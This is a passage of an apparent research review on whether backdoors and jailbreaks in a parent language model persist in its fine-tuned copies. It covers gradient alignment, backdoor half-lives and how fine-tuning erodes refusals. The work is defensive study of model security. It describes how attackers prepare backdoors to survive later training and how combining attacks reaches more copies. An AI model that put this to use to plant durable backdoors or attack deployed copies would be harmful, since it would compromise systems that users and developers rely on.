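Suppose a model has only two weights, the attack gradient is (2, 0) and the step size is 0.1. A training gradient of (−1, 0) gives a dot product of −2, so the attack's loss rises by 0.2. A training gradient of (0, 5) moves the weights five times as far, but the dot product is zero and the attack's loss stays the same. A model can therefore drift a long way from its parent without losing a particular weakness. In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so most training steps should have only a small effect on most weaknesses.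 But small effects add up over thousands of steps if they keep pointing the same way.

Zhan and colleagues measured two properties of their backdoored software agents at release. *Strength* is higher when the model is more certain to give the planted response. *Compatibility* is the part of the training gradient that lies along the backdoor's gradient, and it is negative when ordinary training works against the backdoor. The table compares the simple backdoors with those the attacker prepared to survive later training.

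| Property at release | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the simple backdoor | 9.5 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Strength of the prepared backdoor | 11.5 | 14.3 | 16.1 |
| Compatibility of the simple backdoor | −0.121 | −0.079 | −0.135 |
| Compatibility of the prepared backdoor | +0.001 | +0.016 | +0.024 |

Ordinary training opposed all three simple backdoors, probably because ordinary transcripts teach an agent to carry on with its task, and the planted response interrupts it. Training opposed the 7B model's simple backdoor least, and that backdoor survived best.

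The measures work less well for comparing prepared backdoors across models. The 30B model had the highest strength and compatibility, but its prepared backdoor survived fine-tuning half as often as the 7B model's. Among the 7B variants described earlier, survival rose with strength. Among variants of similar strength, it generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

They also made versions of the 7B model's prepared backdoor with parts of the preparation left out. In two of these, the planted response appeared on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger. Both had negative compatibility, and fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success to zero within one pass through the data. Zhan and colleagues caution that this doesn't separate the effect of compatibility from that of constant misfiring, but the two are probably connected. Every ordinary training example contradicts a backdoor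 that fires on ordinary inputs, so training has much more to correct than when the backdoor fires only on its trigger.

The same should be true of jailbreaks. A weakness that only strange prompts expose will rarely come up in a copy's ordinary work, so training on that work should do little to remove it. These studies didn't measure gradients for jailbreaks, though, and the argument may be weaker for them. Training on helpful answers could make a model more willing to comply in general, which would reinforce some jailbreaks.

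### Where the one-step argument breaks down

A comparison by Cui and colleagues seems to support the argument. They measured how closely the gradient for learning a backdoor aligned with the gradient for learning the ordinary labelling task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For the rare-fragment trigger, the similarity was 0.20, and the backdoor's success fell from 100% to 70% in the clean-up. For P-Trojan's trigger, the similarity was 0.60, and success stayed at 100%.

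These are only two triggers, which may differ in other ways. The gradients are taken with respect to the activity in the model's final layer, not its weights, so they don't fit directly into the equation above. If 0.20 behaved like the dot product in the equation, its positive sign would mean that clean training should have strengthened that backdoor a little. Instead, the backdoor lost nearly a third of its success. The prepared backdoor in the 7B agent also had positive compatibility, and it still failed in about a quarter of cases after fine-tuning.

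One reason is that the equation covers only a single small step. Both gradients change slightly after each step, so gradients that agreed at the start may conflict later. Zhan and colleagues say that their approximation doesn't predict the whole course of training.

The first-order approximation also leaves out curvature. A backdoor that works nearly every time has a loss close to its minimum, where the gradient is almost zero and the first-order term nearly vanishes. Moving far enough from there in almost any direction still raises the loss. Preparing a strong backdoor may help partly by widening the region where the loss stays low, although Zhan and colleagues didn't test this.

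Cui and colleagues include distance in a bound on the backdoor's loss. If further training moves the weights by at most $\Delta$ and doesn't make the model worse at the ordinary task, they argue that

$$L_b(\theta + \delta\theta) \le L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\,\cos\phi$$

where $L_b$ is the backdoor's loss, $\delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $\cos\phi$ is the gradient similarity (0.20 or 0.60 above). $G$ is a limit on the size of the gradients, and $\beta$ and $\upsilon$ are positive constants. The last term, which helps the backdoor, grows in proportion to distance, while the term with $\Delta^2$ grows with its square. Rearranging shows that the loss can't rise as long as

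$$\Delta \le \frac{2\upsilon G\cos\phi}{\beta}$$

With the other constants fixed, tripling the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60 would triple the distance over which the backdoor is guaranteed not to weaken. Beyond that distance, it may or may not weaken. The researchers don't measure the constants, so the distance is unknown. The proof also assumes a simpler kind of network than the ones they tested. But the bound explains how direction and distance could both matter. A weakness that is well aligned with ordinary training could last through a lot of drift and still eventually fade.

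### The same parent trained along a different path

An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how much depends on the route that fine-tuning takes. Before fine-tuning, they secretly rewrote the parent's weights without changing any of its answers. They reordered the units within a layer, and they multiplied some weights by a number and divided others by it, much as 6 × 2 and 3 × 4 give the same product. They then fine-tuned the rewritten parent and attacked its descendants with PGP prompts developed on the original.

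The transfer success rate fell from 69.6% to 18.2% for Llama 2 7B's descendants, and to between 16.4% and 33.8% across all eight families. Performance on ordinary tasks was about the same. After training on mathematics problems, for example, the protected model solved 29.3% of them, compared with 28.3% for a model fine-tuned in the usual way.

The rewritten parent gives the same answers as the original, so it must be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. The entire drop therefore arose during fine-tuning. Reordering units shouldn't affect training, because each unit gets the same updates in its new position. The rescaling probably caused the drop, since the effect of an update of a given size on the model's behaviour depends on the scale of the weights. If so, two descendants with the same parent and the same fine-tuning can lose very different shares of the parent's weaknesses.

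But the drop is almost too large to explain by ancestry. PGP prompts developed on one model often succeeded on more than 60% of requests to descendants of an unrelated model, and the protected descendants were much harder to attack. Removing what they had inherited should have left them about as vulnerable as unrelated models, so the rewriting may have made them more resistant in general, at least to PGP. Attacking them directly would have settled this, but Tan and colleagues report no such test.

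### Traits that pass only between relatives

The clearest evidence that a shared starting point matters comes from a different kind of transfer. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain sequence and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. When both models came from the same parent model, the second also came to favour owls. When the parents were different, the trait generally did not transfer. Broadly harmful behaviour was transmitted in the same way.

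The one-step argument explains why ancestry matters here. Suppose that the teacher is the parent with its weights moved by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. Its outputs then differ from the parent's by roughly $J\,\Delta\theta$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Now train a fresh copy of the parent to match the teacher's outputs, using the squared difference as the loss. One small step moves the copy's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J\,\Delta\theta$, and the dot product of this movement with the teacher's own movement is

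$$\eta\,\Delta\theta^{\top} J^{\top} J\,\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof requires both models to have the same $J$, which they do because they started from the same weights. If the student had started from different weights, the same outputs might push it in any direction.

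A copy that trains on text its sibling wrote may therefore move towards the sibling in ways that aren't visible in the text, which could partly reverse their drift and pass on some of the sibling's weaknesses. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested preferences and general misbehaviour, not whether a particular jailbreak carries over. The mathematics also covers only a single small step from the same starting point, so it should apply less well to siblings that have already moved far apart.

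This seems to conflict with the distillation results of Angell and colleagues, where models from different families became more alike, but the training material probably explains the difference. Their students learned from tens of thousands of full answers to instructions, which contain a lot of information about how the teacher handles language, while filtered numbers contain almost none that an unrelated model can use. When Angell and colleagues distilled one Llama 3 model into a smaller one, similarity hardly changed, perhaps because models from one developer already resemble each other about as much as their sizes allow.

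### Would unrelated models share the weaknesses anyway?

Two models can have the same weakness without inheriting it. According to the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on similar representations because they are all learning about the same world. Angell and colleagues think that transferable jailbreaks exploit these similarities. If they are right, a descendant might keep its parent's weakness for the same reason that an unrelated model has it.

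Their own figures give this some support. Before distillation, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B agreed on about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, compared with one expected by chance. Part of that agreement may be superficial, since two requests for pancake recipes share many words and almost any model would put them close together. But jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs of models, and strong jailbreaks often worked on the unrelated models that Tan and colleagues and Chang and colleagues tested.

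Ancestry may explain little about why weaknesses to strong, general jailbreaks survive further training. Role-play is a plausible example. Any model that learns from human writing learns to speak as a character, and training it further on insurance claims won't remove that ability. A copy would keep such a weakness even if fine-tuning changed most of what it inherited, because the weakness comes from what all these models learn rather than from a particular set of weights.

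Convergence doesn't explain the more specific weaknesses. For example, GCG strings developed on Llama 2 7B and a close relative almost never worked on descendants of Llama 2 13B. Backdoors are the extreme case, since unrelated models don't share them. A backdoor survives in a descendant because later training didn't remove it.

Angell and colleagues found that similarity predicted transfer more reliably among larger models. If large models are also becoming more alike, as the hypothesis holds, a copy will share more of its weaknesses with unrelated models. Comparing a copy only with its parent would then understate the problem, because the copy could diverge greatly and still be vulnerable to attacks that work on almost every model.

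## Can the decay be written as a curve?

A curve can describe how fast one weakness fades under one kind of training, but it rarely fits another weakness or even the next stretch of training. The backdoor results of Zhan and colleagues imply half-lives from about 800 to 7,000 updates. In the one model they trained for longer, the decay almost stopped, then resumed when the training data changed.

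### What belongs on the horizontal axis

The decay has little to do with calendar time, although time is the easiest thing to put on the horizontal axis. A copy stored on disk for a year is still identical to its parent. A deployed copy that only answers questions keeps the same weights all year, although its context changes. But a developer can change a small model's weights in under an hour by fine-tuning it.

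Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, define a backdoor's survivability as the number of later training rounds for which its success rate stays above a threshold, which they set at 50%. They planted backdoors in small image classifiers and then fine-tuned the classifiers repeatedly. Each round used new pictures altered slightly more than the last set, for example by rotating handwritten digits another four degrees. The backdoors faded gradually.

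The effect of a training round varies, though. When Li and colleagues made the pictures change more between rounds, the backdoors died sooner. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survivability to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. Adding passes through the same data took a lot of compute and didn't reliably shorten a backdoor's life.

Counting single updates has the same problem, because a large update does more than a small one. The distance the weights have moved reflects size but not direction, and a long move in the wrong direction can leave a weakness untouched. Angell and colleagues' similarity score may be better, since it compares how two models represent text. But neither Zhan and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report it for their descendants, so we can't plot their results against it.

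Another candidate is how much the copy has learned. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters of six sizes on Llama 2 7B Chat, using either general instructions or recent news articles. He measured forgetting by how badly each copy predicted the parent's word choices on Wikipedia text. Forgetting was almost linear in the loss on the new task, whatever the adapter's size. A straight line explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and 97.4% for the news.

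If weaknesses fade the way everything else does, training should remove them only while the copy is still learning. This is a conjecture, because Kalajdzievski didn't measure whether attacks transfer.

He also showed that a model can drift without its score changing much. After 200 updates, a descendant answered 52.0% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 54.1% for its parent, but the two gave the same answer on only 67.2% of the questions. An attack success rate could hide similar drift, because a descendant could fall to as many attacks as its parent but to different ones.

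### Half-lives from the backdoor figures

Zhan and colleagues give their results by number of updates, so the estimates here use that axis. An exponential decay loses the same fraction of what is left in every equal stretch of training. If $S_0$ is the success rate at release, $S(n)$ is the rate after $n$ updates and $h$ is the half-life, then

$$S(n) = S_0\, 2^{-n/h} \qquad\qquad h = \frac{n \ln 2}{\ln\left(S_0/S(n)\right)}$$

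The simple backdoor's success rate in the 7B model fell from 100% to 20% in 3,000 updates. Its half-life is therefore 3,000 × ln 2 / ln 5, or about 1,290 updates. The other rows use the same calculation and assume that the prepared backdoors also worked every time at release.

| Backdoor | Success after 3,000 updates | Implied half-life (updates) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 3B | 8% | 820 |
| Simple, 7B | 20% | 1,290 |
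| Simple, 30B | 7% | 780 |
| Prepared, 3B | 21% | 1,330 |
| Prepared, 7B | 74% | 6,910 |
| Prepared, 30B | 37% | 2,090 |
| Simple, 3B, overlapping data | 49% | 2,920 |
| Simple, 7B, overlapping data | 40% | 2,270 |

Chance accounts for some of the spread in half-lives. With 20 successes in 100 cases, the true rate could easily lie between 13% and 29%, which puts the half-life between about 1,000 and 1,700 updates. The 3B and 30B values for the simple backdoor are indistinguishable. In the 7B model, the attacker's preparation made the half-life five times longer than the simple backdoor's, a gap that chance can't explain.

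### Where the exponential fails

A curve can always be fitted through two points, so it needs to be tested on a third. The 7B model provides one because it received 3,100 more updates on the same transcripts. With a half-life of 1,290 updates, success should have dropped from 20% to about 4%, but it dropped only to 17%. That implies a half-life of about 13,000 updates for this second stretch, ten times longer than for the first.

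We can repair the curve by adding a floor $F$ that success never falls below:

$$S(n) = F + (S_0 - F)\,2^{-n/h}$$

A curve with a floor of 17% and a half-life of about 630 updates reproduces both measurements, but not the later fall to 2% on fresh transcripts, which is far below that floor. The half-life during that fall was about 1,000 updates, close to its initial value, as expected if forgetting tracks learning, which it did in Kalajdzievski's experiments.

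Two measurements can't settle the shape of the curve either. A power law, $S(n) = (1 + n/c)^{-k}$, passes through the same two points with $c = 2.7$ and $k = 0.23$. On this curve, success halves after about 50 updates, while on the curve with a floor it halves after about 840. Neither smooth curve would produce the ups and downs that Zhan and colleagues saw during fine-tuning. They tested the same 100 cases each time and always took the model's most probable next fragment, so a second test of the same weights would have given the same result. The fluctuations came from real changes in the model, as individual cases stopped working and started again.

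The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia are even harder to reconcile with exponential decay, because two of them reversed in rank during training, and exponential curves that start at the same height never cross later.

The flat stage under reinforcement learning was too short to test the exponential. Because of its lower learning rate and fewer updates, it was equivalent to only about one and a half fine-tuning updates, after which an exponential with a half-life of 1,290 would have lost less than a thousandth of its starting value. Even if each of the 150 updates counted as a full fine-tuning update, the predicted fall would be from 20% to 18.5%, which 100 test cases couldn't detect. No decay curve allows a rise, so the increases in two of the models would count against the exponential if they were real.

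The half-life can also depend on whether training uses replay, a choice unrelated to the attack. The 67% that Cui and colleagues measured for their prepared backdoor without replay implies a half-life of about 1.7 rounds of new tasks. With replay there was no decay, so the half-life has no upper limit.

### Does longer training weaken jailbreaks?

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of how training length affects jailbreak transfer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on general instructions with different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, then attacked each resulting model with PGP. The transfer success rate was largely stable, with no systematic rise or fall.

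An exponential curve does not fit this decay. PGP succeeded on 87% of requests to the parent and 69% of requests to the descendant that had made a single pass. If the decay were exponential, its half-life would be about three passes, and a second pass would have lowered the rate to about 55%. Evidently most of the loss came early, and further passes lowered the rate only slightly.

The backdoor in the 7B agent also held steady when the same transcripts were repeated, so the jailbreak result may reflect the repeated data more than anything specific to jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues didn't extend the training with new material, which a copy would encounter as it kept gaining experience. The learning rate's lack of effect is more surprising, given how much it mattered to the backdoors of Li and colleagues. But Li and colleagues raised it a hundredfold, which damaged the classifiers, while Tan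 and colleagues stayed within the range that a developer might use.

Image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on later versions of the same model lost about five sixths of their effect after two more training passes, a half-life of about 0.8 passes. The two experiments used different kinds of attack and training, but the contrast shows that a half-life measured in one is a poor guide to the other.

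### Published decay laws

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, come closest to a decay law for attacks. They consider a model owner who hands out training one step at a time to many outside trainers, some of them malicious. They assume that each clean step reduces a backdoor's success by some proportion. The *absorption lifespan* is the number of consecutive clean steps before that success falls below a threshold.

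With a success-rate threshold of 50%, they estimated a lifespan of 27 steps for a backdoor in a small image classifier. If the success rate started near 100%, fell by the same proportion at each step, and dropped below half at the 28th step, it fell by about 2.4% per step. The half-life is then nearly fifty times shorter than that of the simple backdoor in the 7B agent. One likely reason is that this backdoor took only two poisoned steps to plant, while Zhan and colleagues used 1,000 updates to plant theirs.

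The more useful part of their work for copies is what happens when the clean steps are interrupted. Suppose that each step is clean with probability $q$ and reinforces the backdoor with probability $p = 1 - q$, and that a single reinforcing step undoes all the decay so far. To bring a backdoor with lifespan $\pi$ below the threshold, training needs $\pi + 1$ clean steps in a row. The average wait for such a run is

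$$\mu = \frac{1 - q^{\pi+1}}{p\, q^{\pi+1}}$$

A backdoor with a lifespan of 27 steps takes 28 steps to fade if nothing reinforces it. If one step in ten reinforces it, fading takes about 180 steps, and if half of them do, it takes more than 500 million. Seddik and colleagues saw this persistence in their classifier, where the backdoor still succeeded 99.5% of the time after 10,000 steps when half the trainers were malicious and nobody checked their work.

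Ordinary training can reinforce a weakness by accident, as replay did for the prepared backdoor, even when nobody is attacking the copy. The assumption that one reinforcing step undoes all the decay is deliberately pessimistic, and weaker reinforcement would delay the decay less. Still, a half-life measured in training without any reinforcement may be far too short for a copy whose experience occasionally exercises the weakness.

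Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that the number of clean updates needed to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean model is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. This implies a different curve, in which the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates so far. The distance has no constant half-life, because each halving takes as many updates as all the training before it.

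The theorem covers only clean data of the same kind as the original and losses with a single smooth valley, which neural networks don't have. It implies that a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker poisons a larger share of the data, but in the paper's experiments this was true only up to a point, after which heavier poisoning made the backdoor fade sooner.

Kalajdzievski fitted a power law too. In his experiments, forgetting grew as a power of the number of updates and of the number of weights trained, starting above zero because even the parent doesn't predict its own words with certainty. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found forgetting similarly predictable from the amount of fine-tuning data and the size of the model, but with constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Both laws describe how a model gets worse at predicting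 ordinary text. An attack's success depends on whether a particular response crosses a threshold, so it needn't follow the same curve.

A few researchers have measured transfer at successive points in training, all with image classifiers. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) saved a classifier after each pass through its data and developed altered pictures on the saved versions. Pictures from passes close to the final one did at least 93% as much damage to the final classifier as to the version they came from. They also transferred better than pictures developed on classifiers trained the same way from different random starts. This gap would be expected if transfer decays with distance, but neighbouring points in one run cover only the beginning of a decay curve.

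*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) covers the far end of the curve, where two networks start from unrelated random weights. After every training step, BenShmuel measured the angle between the changes to a picture that would best fool each network. The two directions began to line up within the first few steps, before either network had improved at its task. If the same is true of language models, it supports setting the floor of the curve at the success rate of attacks on unrelated models.

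### An illustrative model

The model below offers one explanation for why a weakness might persist for a long time and then disappear quickly. It is an illustration, not a published law, and no data support its particular numbers.

Suppose that an attack works on the parent with a margin $m$, meaning that it pushes the model past the point of compliance by that amount. Let $d$ be the amount of drift, counted as a number of small independent changes to the copy. On average, each unit of drift reduces the margin by $a$. Drift also has a random part, which sometimes helps the attack and sometimes hurts it. Random pushes partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of their number, giving a spread of $b\sqrt{d}$. The margin on the descendant is then $m - ad + b\sqrt{d}\,Z$, where $Z$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). The attack transfers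 if the margin is still positive, which has probability

$$P(d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - a\,d}{b\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the bell curve that lies below $x$. The table uses $m = 2$ and $b = 1$.

| Drift $d$ | Drift that works against the attack ($a = 1$) | Undirected drift ($a = 0$) | Exponential with a half-life of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
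| 2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

When drift works against the attack, transfer hardly changes at first and then falls faster than exponentially. A developer who tests a lightly trained copy could therefore conclude that the weakness is permanent when it is about to disappear. The attack loses half its success at a drift of $d = m/a$, so doubling the margin $m$ doubles the drift needed to reach that point.

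Undirected drift protects much more slowly. Doubling the margin quadruples the drift needed for the same protection, because only the random part contributes. In this version of the model, transfer never falls below 0.5, but that limit is artificial because nothing in the model pulls the copy towards the behaviour of unrelated models. If $a$ is negative, drift strengthens the attack, as memories of ordinary work did for some agents.

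In this model, a strong attack outlasts a weak one on the same copies because it has a larger margin. Among the GCG prompts that worked on Llama 2 7B, about 54% carried over to its descendants, compared with about 80% for PGP. Both attacks faced the same descendants, so if drift affected them equally, the difference comes from their margins. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the two percentages shows that PGP's margin was larger by about 0.7 of the random spread.

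Real sets of attacks mix large and small margins, and the decay curve for the whole set can have a different shape from the curve for any single margin. For example, if 80 of 100 attacks have a margin of 1, the other 20 have a margin of 10, and $a = b = 1$, then the share that still work is 60% at $d = 1$, 39% at $d = 2$, 25% at $d = 4$ and 16% at $d = 8$. Each doubling of drift removes a little over a third of what is left, which looks like a power law. Extending that power law to $d = 16$ would give about 10%, but the actual share is about 1%, because most of the attacks with a margin of 10 have failed by then too.

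The 100 test cases of Zhan and colleagues may be such a mixture. Some probably trigger the backdoor by a wide margin and others only just, and those near the threshold would switch between triggering it and not as training slightly changed the weights. The decline would then be steep at first, slower later, and uneven throughout.

### Why siblings are harder targets

An attack developed on one sibling may fail on another because both have drifted from their parent. The attack may depend on something the first sibling acquired as it drifted, which the second never had. The second sibling's own changes may also stop the attack from working.

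For weights, the geometry is exact. Suppose that both siblings moved a distance $r$ from the parent, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between their movements, which is 1 if they moved in the same direction and 0 if the directions were unrelated. The distance between them is

$$r\sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ this equals $r$, so the siblings are as far from each other as from the parent. Above 0.5, an attacker with access to one sibling would be better placed to attack another sibling than an attacker with access to the parent.

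In the margin model, siblings with unrelated drifts behave like a parent and a child with twice the drift, provided that undoing one sibling's drift reduces the attack's margin as much as adding the other's does. For $m = 2$, $a = b = 1$ and $d = 1$, an attack has an 84% chance of transferring from the parent but a 50% chance of transferring between siblings. If the drift is undirected, the drop is small, from 84% to 76% at $d = 4$.

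### A million copies

Suppose an attack always works on the parent, its retention is 20%, and the parent has a million descendants. If each descendant is either vulnerable or safe, about 200,000 are still vulnerable. Even with a constant half-life, reducing a million vulnerable copies to one would take about 20 half-lives, or 26,000 updates per copy at the decay rate of the simple 7B backdoor.

An attacker can also use more than one attack. If ten attacks each work on 20% of copies, independently of one another, then $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, of copies resist all ten, and the attacker reaches the other 89%. With 21 such attacks, the attacker reaches more than 99%.

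Real attacks aren't independent, because they often exploit the same gap and some copies resist every attack better than others do. Suppose that half the copies are hardened and fall to each attack 5% of the time, while the other half fall 35% of the time. The average is still 20%, but ten attacks now reach only 69% of copies. If all ten exploit the same gap, they reach 20%, the same as one. Prompts found by a single search method on a single parent are probably closer to this second case. An attacker who wants to reach more copies would do better to combine attacks that work in different ways, such as role-play and GCG strings.

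The estimate of 200,000 also depends on reading a retention of 20% as one vulnerable copy in five. For the backdoors, the figure instead measures how often one copy was vulnerable. Zhan and colleagues tested a single descendant in 100 situations, and the backdoor fired in 20 of them. If all million descendants were like that one, every copy would be vulnerable in about a fifth of situations. An attacker who could place the trigger in ten unrelated situations would then expect to succeed at least once against about 89% of the copies, using one attack instead of ten.

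## Can further training protect a copy without opening new weaknesses?

Further training often protects a copy from attacks developed on its parent, but it rarely makes the copy harder to attack directly. Ordinary training data leave a copy about as vulnerable as before or slightly more so, and harmful data make it far more vulnerable. Safety training helps, but only modestly against a strong jailbreak. Secretly rewriting the parent's weights before fine-tuning reduced transfer the most, though the usual explanation doesn't fully account for the drop.

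A transfer rate can hide new weaknesses because it counts only attacks made for the parent. Suppose a publisher of detective novels fine-tunes a copy of its assistant to write crosswords. Readers could get the parent to reveal an ending by asking for the murderer's diary entry, but the copy refuses that request. However, when a reader asks for a crossword about the last chapter, the copy includes the murderer's name as an answer, which the parent would have refused to do. The transfer rate is zero even though the copy has a new weakness.

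A copy's *total vulnerability* is the share of forbidden requests that an attacker can get answered by any means, including attacks developed on the copy itself. Researchers can't try every attack, so they run a particular search method directly on the copy, which gives a lower bound on its total vulnerability.

### Transfer can fall while total vulnerability rises

For example, when Tan and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, it succeeded on 24% of requests. The same prompts succeeded on only 9.4% of requests to the model's five descendants, a drop of about 60%. But GCG run directly on the descendants succeeded on 29.6%, more than on the parent. An attacker who tried both the old and new prompts would succeed on between 29.6% and 39% of requests, depending on how much the two sets of successes overlap.

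The rise from 24% to 29.6% could be chance, since the parent's figure comes from a single search on each of 100 requests. GCG's direct success rate was higher on the descendants than on the parent in seven of the eight model families and lower in the other. On average, it rose by 1.8 percentage points, and AutoDAN's rose by 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore barely changed how easy the models were to attack directly.

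A copy can also acquire a weakness that its parent never had. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is a descendant of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, specialized for cybersecurity work. The descendant was better than Llama at recognizing malicious commands in PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows, when the commands were in their usual form. But when researchers rewrote malicious commands without changing what they did, the descendant missed some that Llama caught. Both models relied on the same internal pathway for the judgement, which the descendant had inherited, but fine-tuning had tied that pathway more closely to particular telltale words. The transfer success rate would not include these failures, because it counts only attacks that also work on the parent.

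### What ordinary training data do to a copy

Further training can weaken a model's refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only 10 harmful examples. Even fine-tuning on common collections of harmless instructions weakened models' refusals. Later work has tried to find out which properties of the data cause the damage.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six datasets. Four were ordinary and two consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. They attacked each copy with GCG and two similar automated searches, AutoPrompt and PEZ, on 80 harmful requests. They also sent 400 harmful requests without an attack. The table gives success rates in per cent.

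| Training data | Examples | GCG | Average of the three attacks | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 0 | 13.8 | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Law | 500 | 18.8 | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Harmful, first set | 4,948 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.0 |
| Harmful, second set | 4,994 | 56.3 | 61.7 | 62.3 |

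The researchers present the legal and cybersecurity results as evidence of accidental vulnerability, but the effect is small. The largest increase in GCG's success on an ordinary copy, from 13.8% to 18.8%, is four more requests out of 80. Any one of these increases could be due to chance. They are more believable together because all four averages rose by about as much as direct attacks gained on the descendants that Tan and colleagues trained. Pandey and colleagues also ran PEZ on copies of Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon 7B. Ordinary data raised its success by at most 1.2 points on either model, while harmful data raised it by 17 to 31 points.

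The total number of successful attacks can change only slightly while the mix of successful requests changes more. On the copy trained on legal text, GCG succeeded on five of 21 copyright requests, such as reproducing song lyrics, up from two on the parent. It succeeded on four of 17 requests for manipulative writing, up from two, but on five of 16 cybercrime requests, down from six. These counts are tiny, but we would expect this pattern if old weaknesses closed while new ones opened.

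Pandey and colleagues tested a stronger attack, which adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt's words inside the model and so needs full access to the copy. It succeeded 62.5% of the time on the parent. They tested each copy ten times over the next 500 updates on ordinary data, and the success rate moved between 57.5% and 71.3% with no consistent trend. An attack carried over from the parent may fade as a copy trains, but these copies did not become steadily harder to attack directly.

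### Which properties of the data matter

Pandey and colleagues ranked the datasets by each of 13 measurable properties and compared each ranking with the ranking by average attack success. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Six properties had statistically significant correlations with attack success.

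| Property of the training data | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| Longer answers | 0.71 |
| More toxic prompts | 0.71 |
| More toxic answers | 0.70 |
| More varied vocabulary in prompts | 0.61 |
| More positive sentiment in prompts | −0.66 |
| More varied vocabulary in answers | −0.71 |

These correlations are much weaker evidence than their significance levels suggest. The reported levels match a sample of 18 (six datasets times three attacks), but three attacks on the same copy are not independent tests of its training data. With six datasets, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does.

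The two harmful datasets probably produce most of the pattern. Their answers average 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 45 to 65 for the general, engineering and legal sets, and longer answers tend to repeat more words, which lowers the measure of variety. Of those three ordinary sets, the legal one had the least toxic prompts and the shortest answers, with the most varied vocabulary. According to the correlations, it should have been the safest, but its copy was the easiest of the three to attack. The study shows that training on harmful data makes a copy less safe, but a developer can't use it to determine which of two harmless datasets is safer.

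The researchers also argue that toxic prompts raise vulnerability mainly by causing drift, measured as the change in a model's internal activity between tests 50 updates apart. They estimate that drift accounts for 93% of the effect. If so, drift made these copies less safe rather than protecting them. But the amount of drift is a poor guide to vulnerability. Over the ten tests, the copy trained on general instructions drifted about eight times as far in total as the legal copy, yet its average attack success rose by less (1.6 points compared with 2.9). This fits the argument that the direction of drift matters more than the distance.

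Another property of the new data is how closely they resemble the examples that taught the parent to refuse. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested this on parents built for the study, because developers seldom publish their safety data. The researchers trained the raw Llama 2 models on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals of harmful requests. For each later task, they used either the refusals whose internal activity in the model was most similar to that of the task's data, the least similar ones, or a random set. They then fine-tuned the models on the task and counted harmful answers to plain harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers when the parent's training included 5,000 refusals.

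| Later training | 7B, similar refusals | 7B, dissimilar refusals | 13B, similar refusals | 13B, dissimilar refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| General instructions | 44.7 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| Summarizing chats | 39.0 | 35.7 | 80.3 | 70.0 |

Dissimilar refusals lasted better in every comparison. The largest gap, 10.33 points, is the researchers' main result and comes from the 13B model trained on summaries. But the 13B parents with dissimilar refusals were already 6.3 points safer on average before the later training, so their refusals may have lasted only slightly better. The two kinds of 7B parent started equally safe, and similarity made a difference of 3 to 5 points, while harmless training raised harmful answers by about 30 points or more in both. With only 1,000 refusals, random sets sometimes lasted worse than the most similar ones. Similarity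 probably matters, but it explains a small part of the loss of safety.

These copies lost far more of their refusals than Tan and colleagues' copies, which still refused nearly every plain request after training on the same kind of general instructions. The most likely reason is the parents' training. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models on human preferences as well as examples, while the reconstructed parents had seen at most about 7,700 refusals. How much safety a copy loses through experience therefore depends on how thoroughly its parent was trained.

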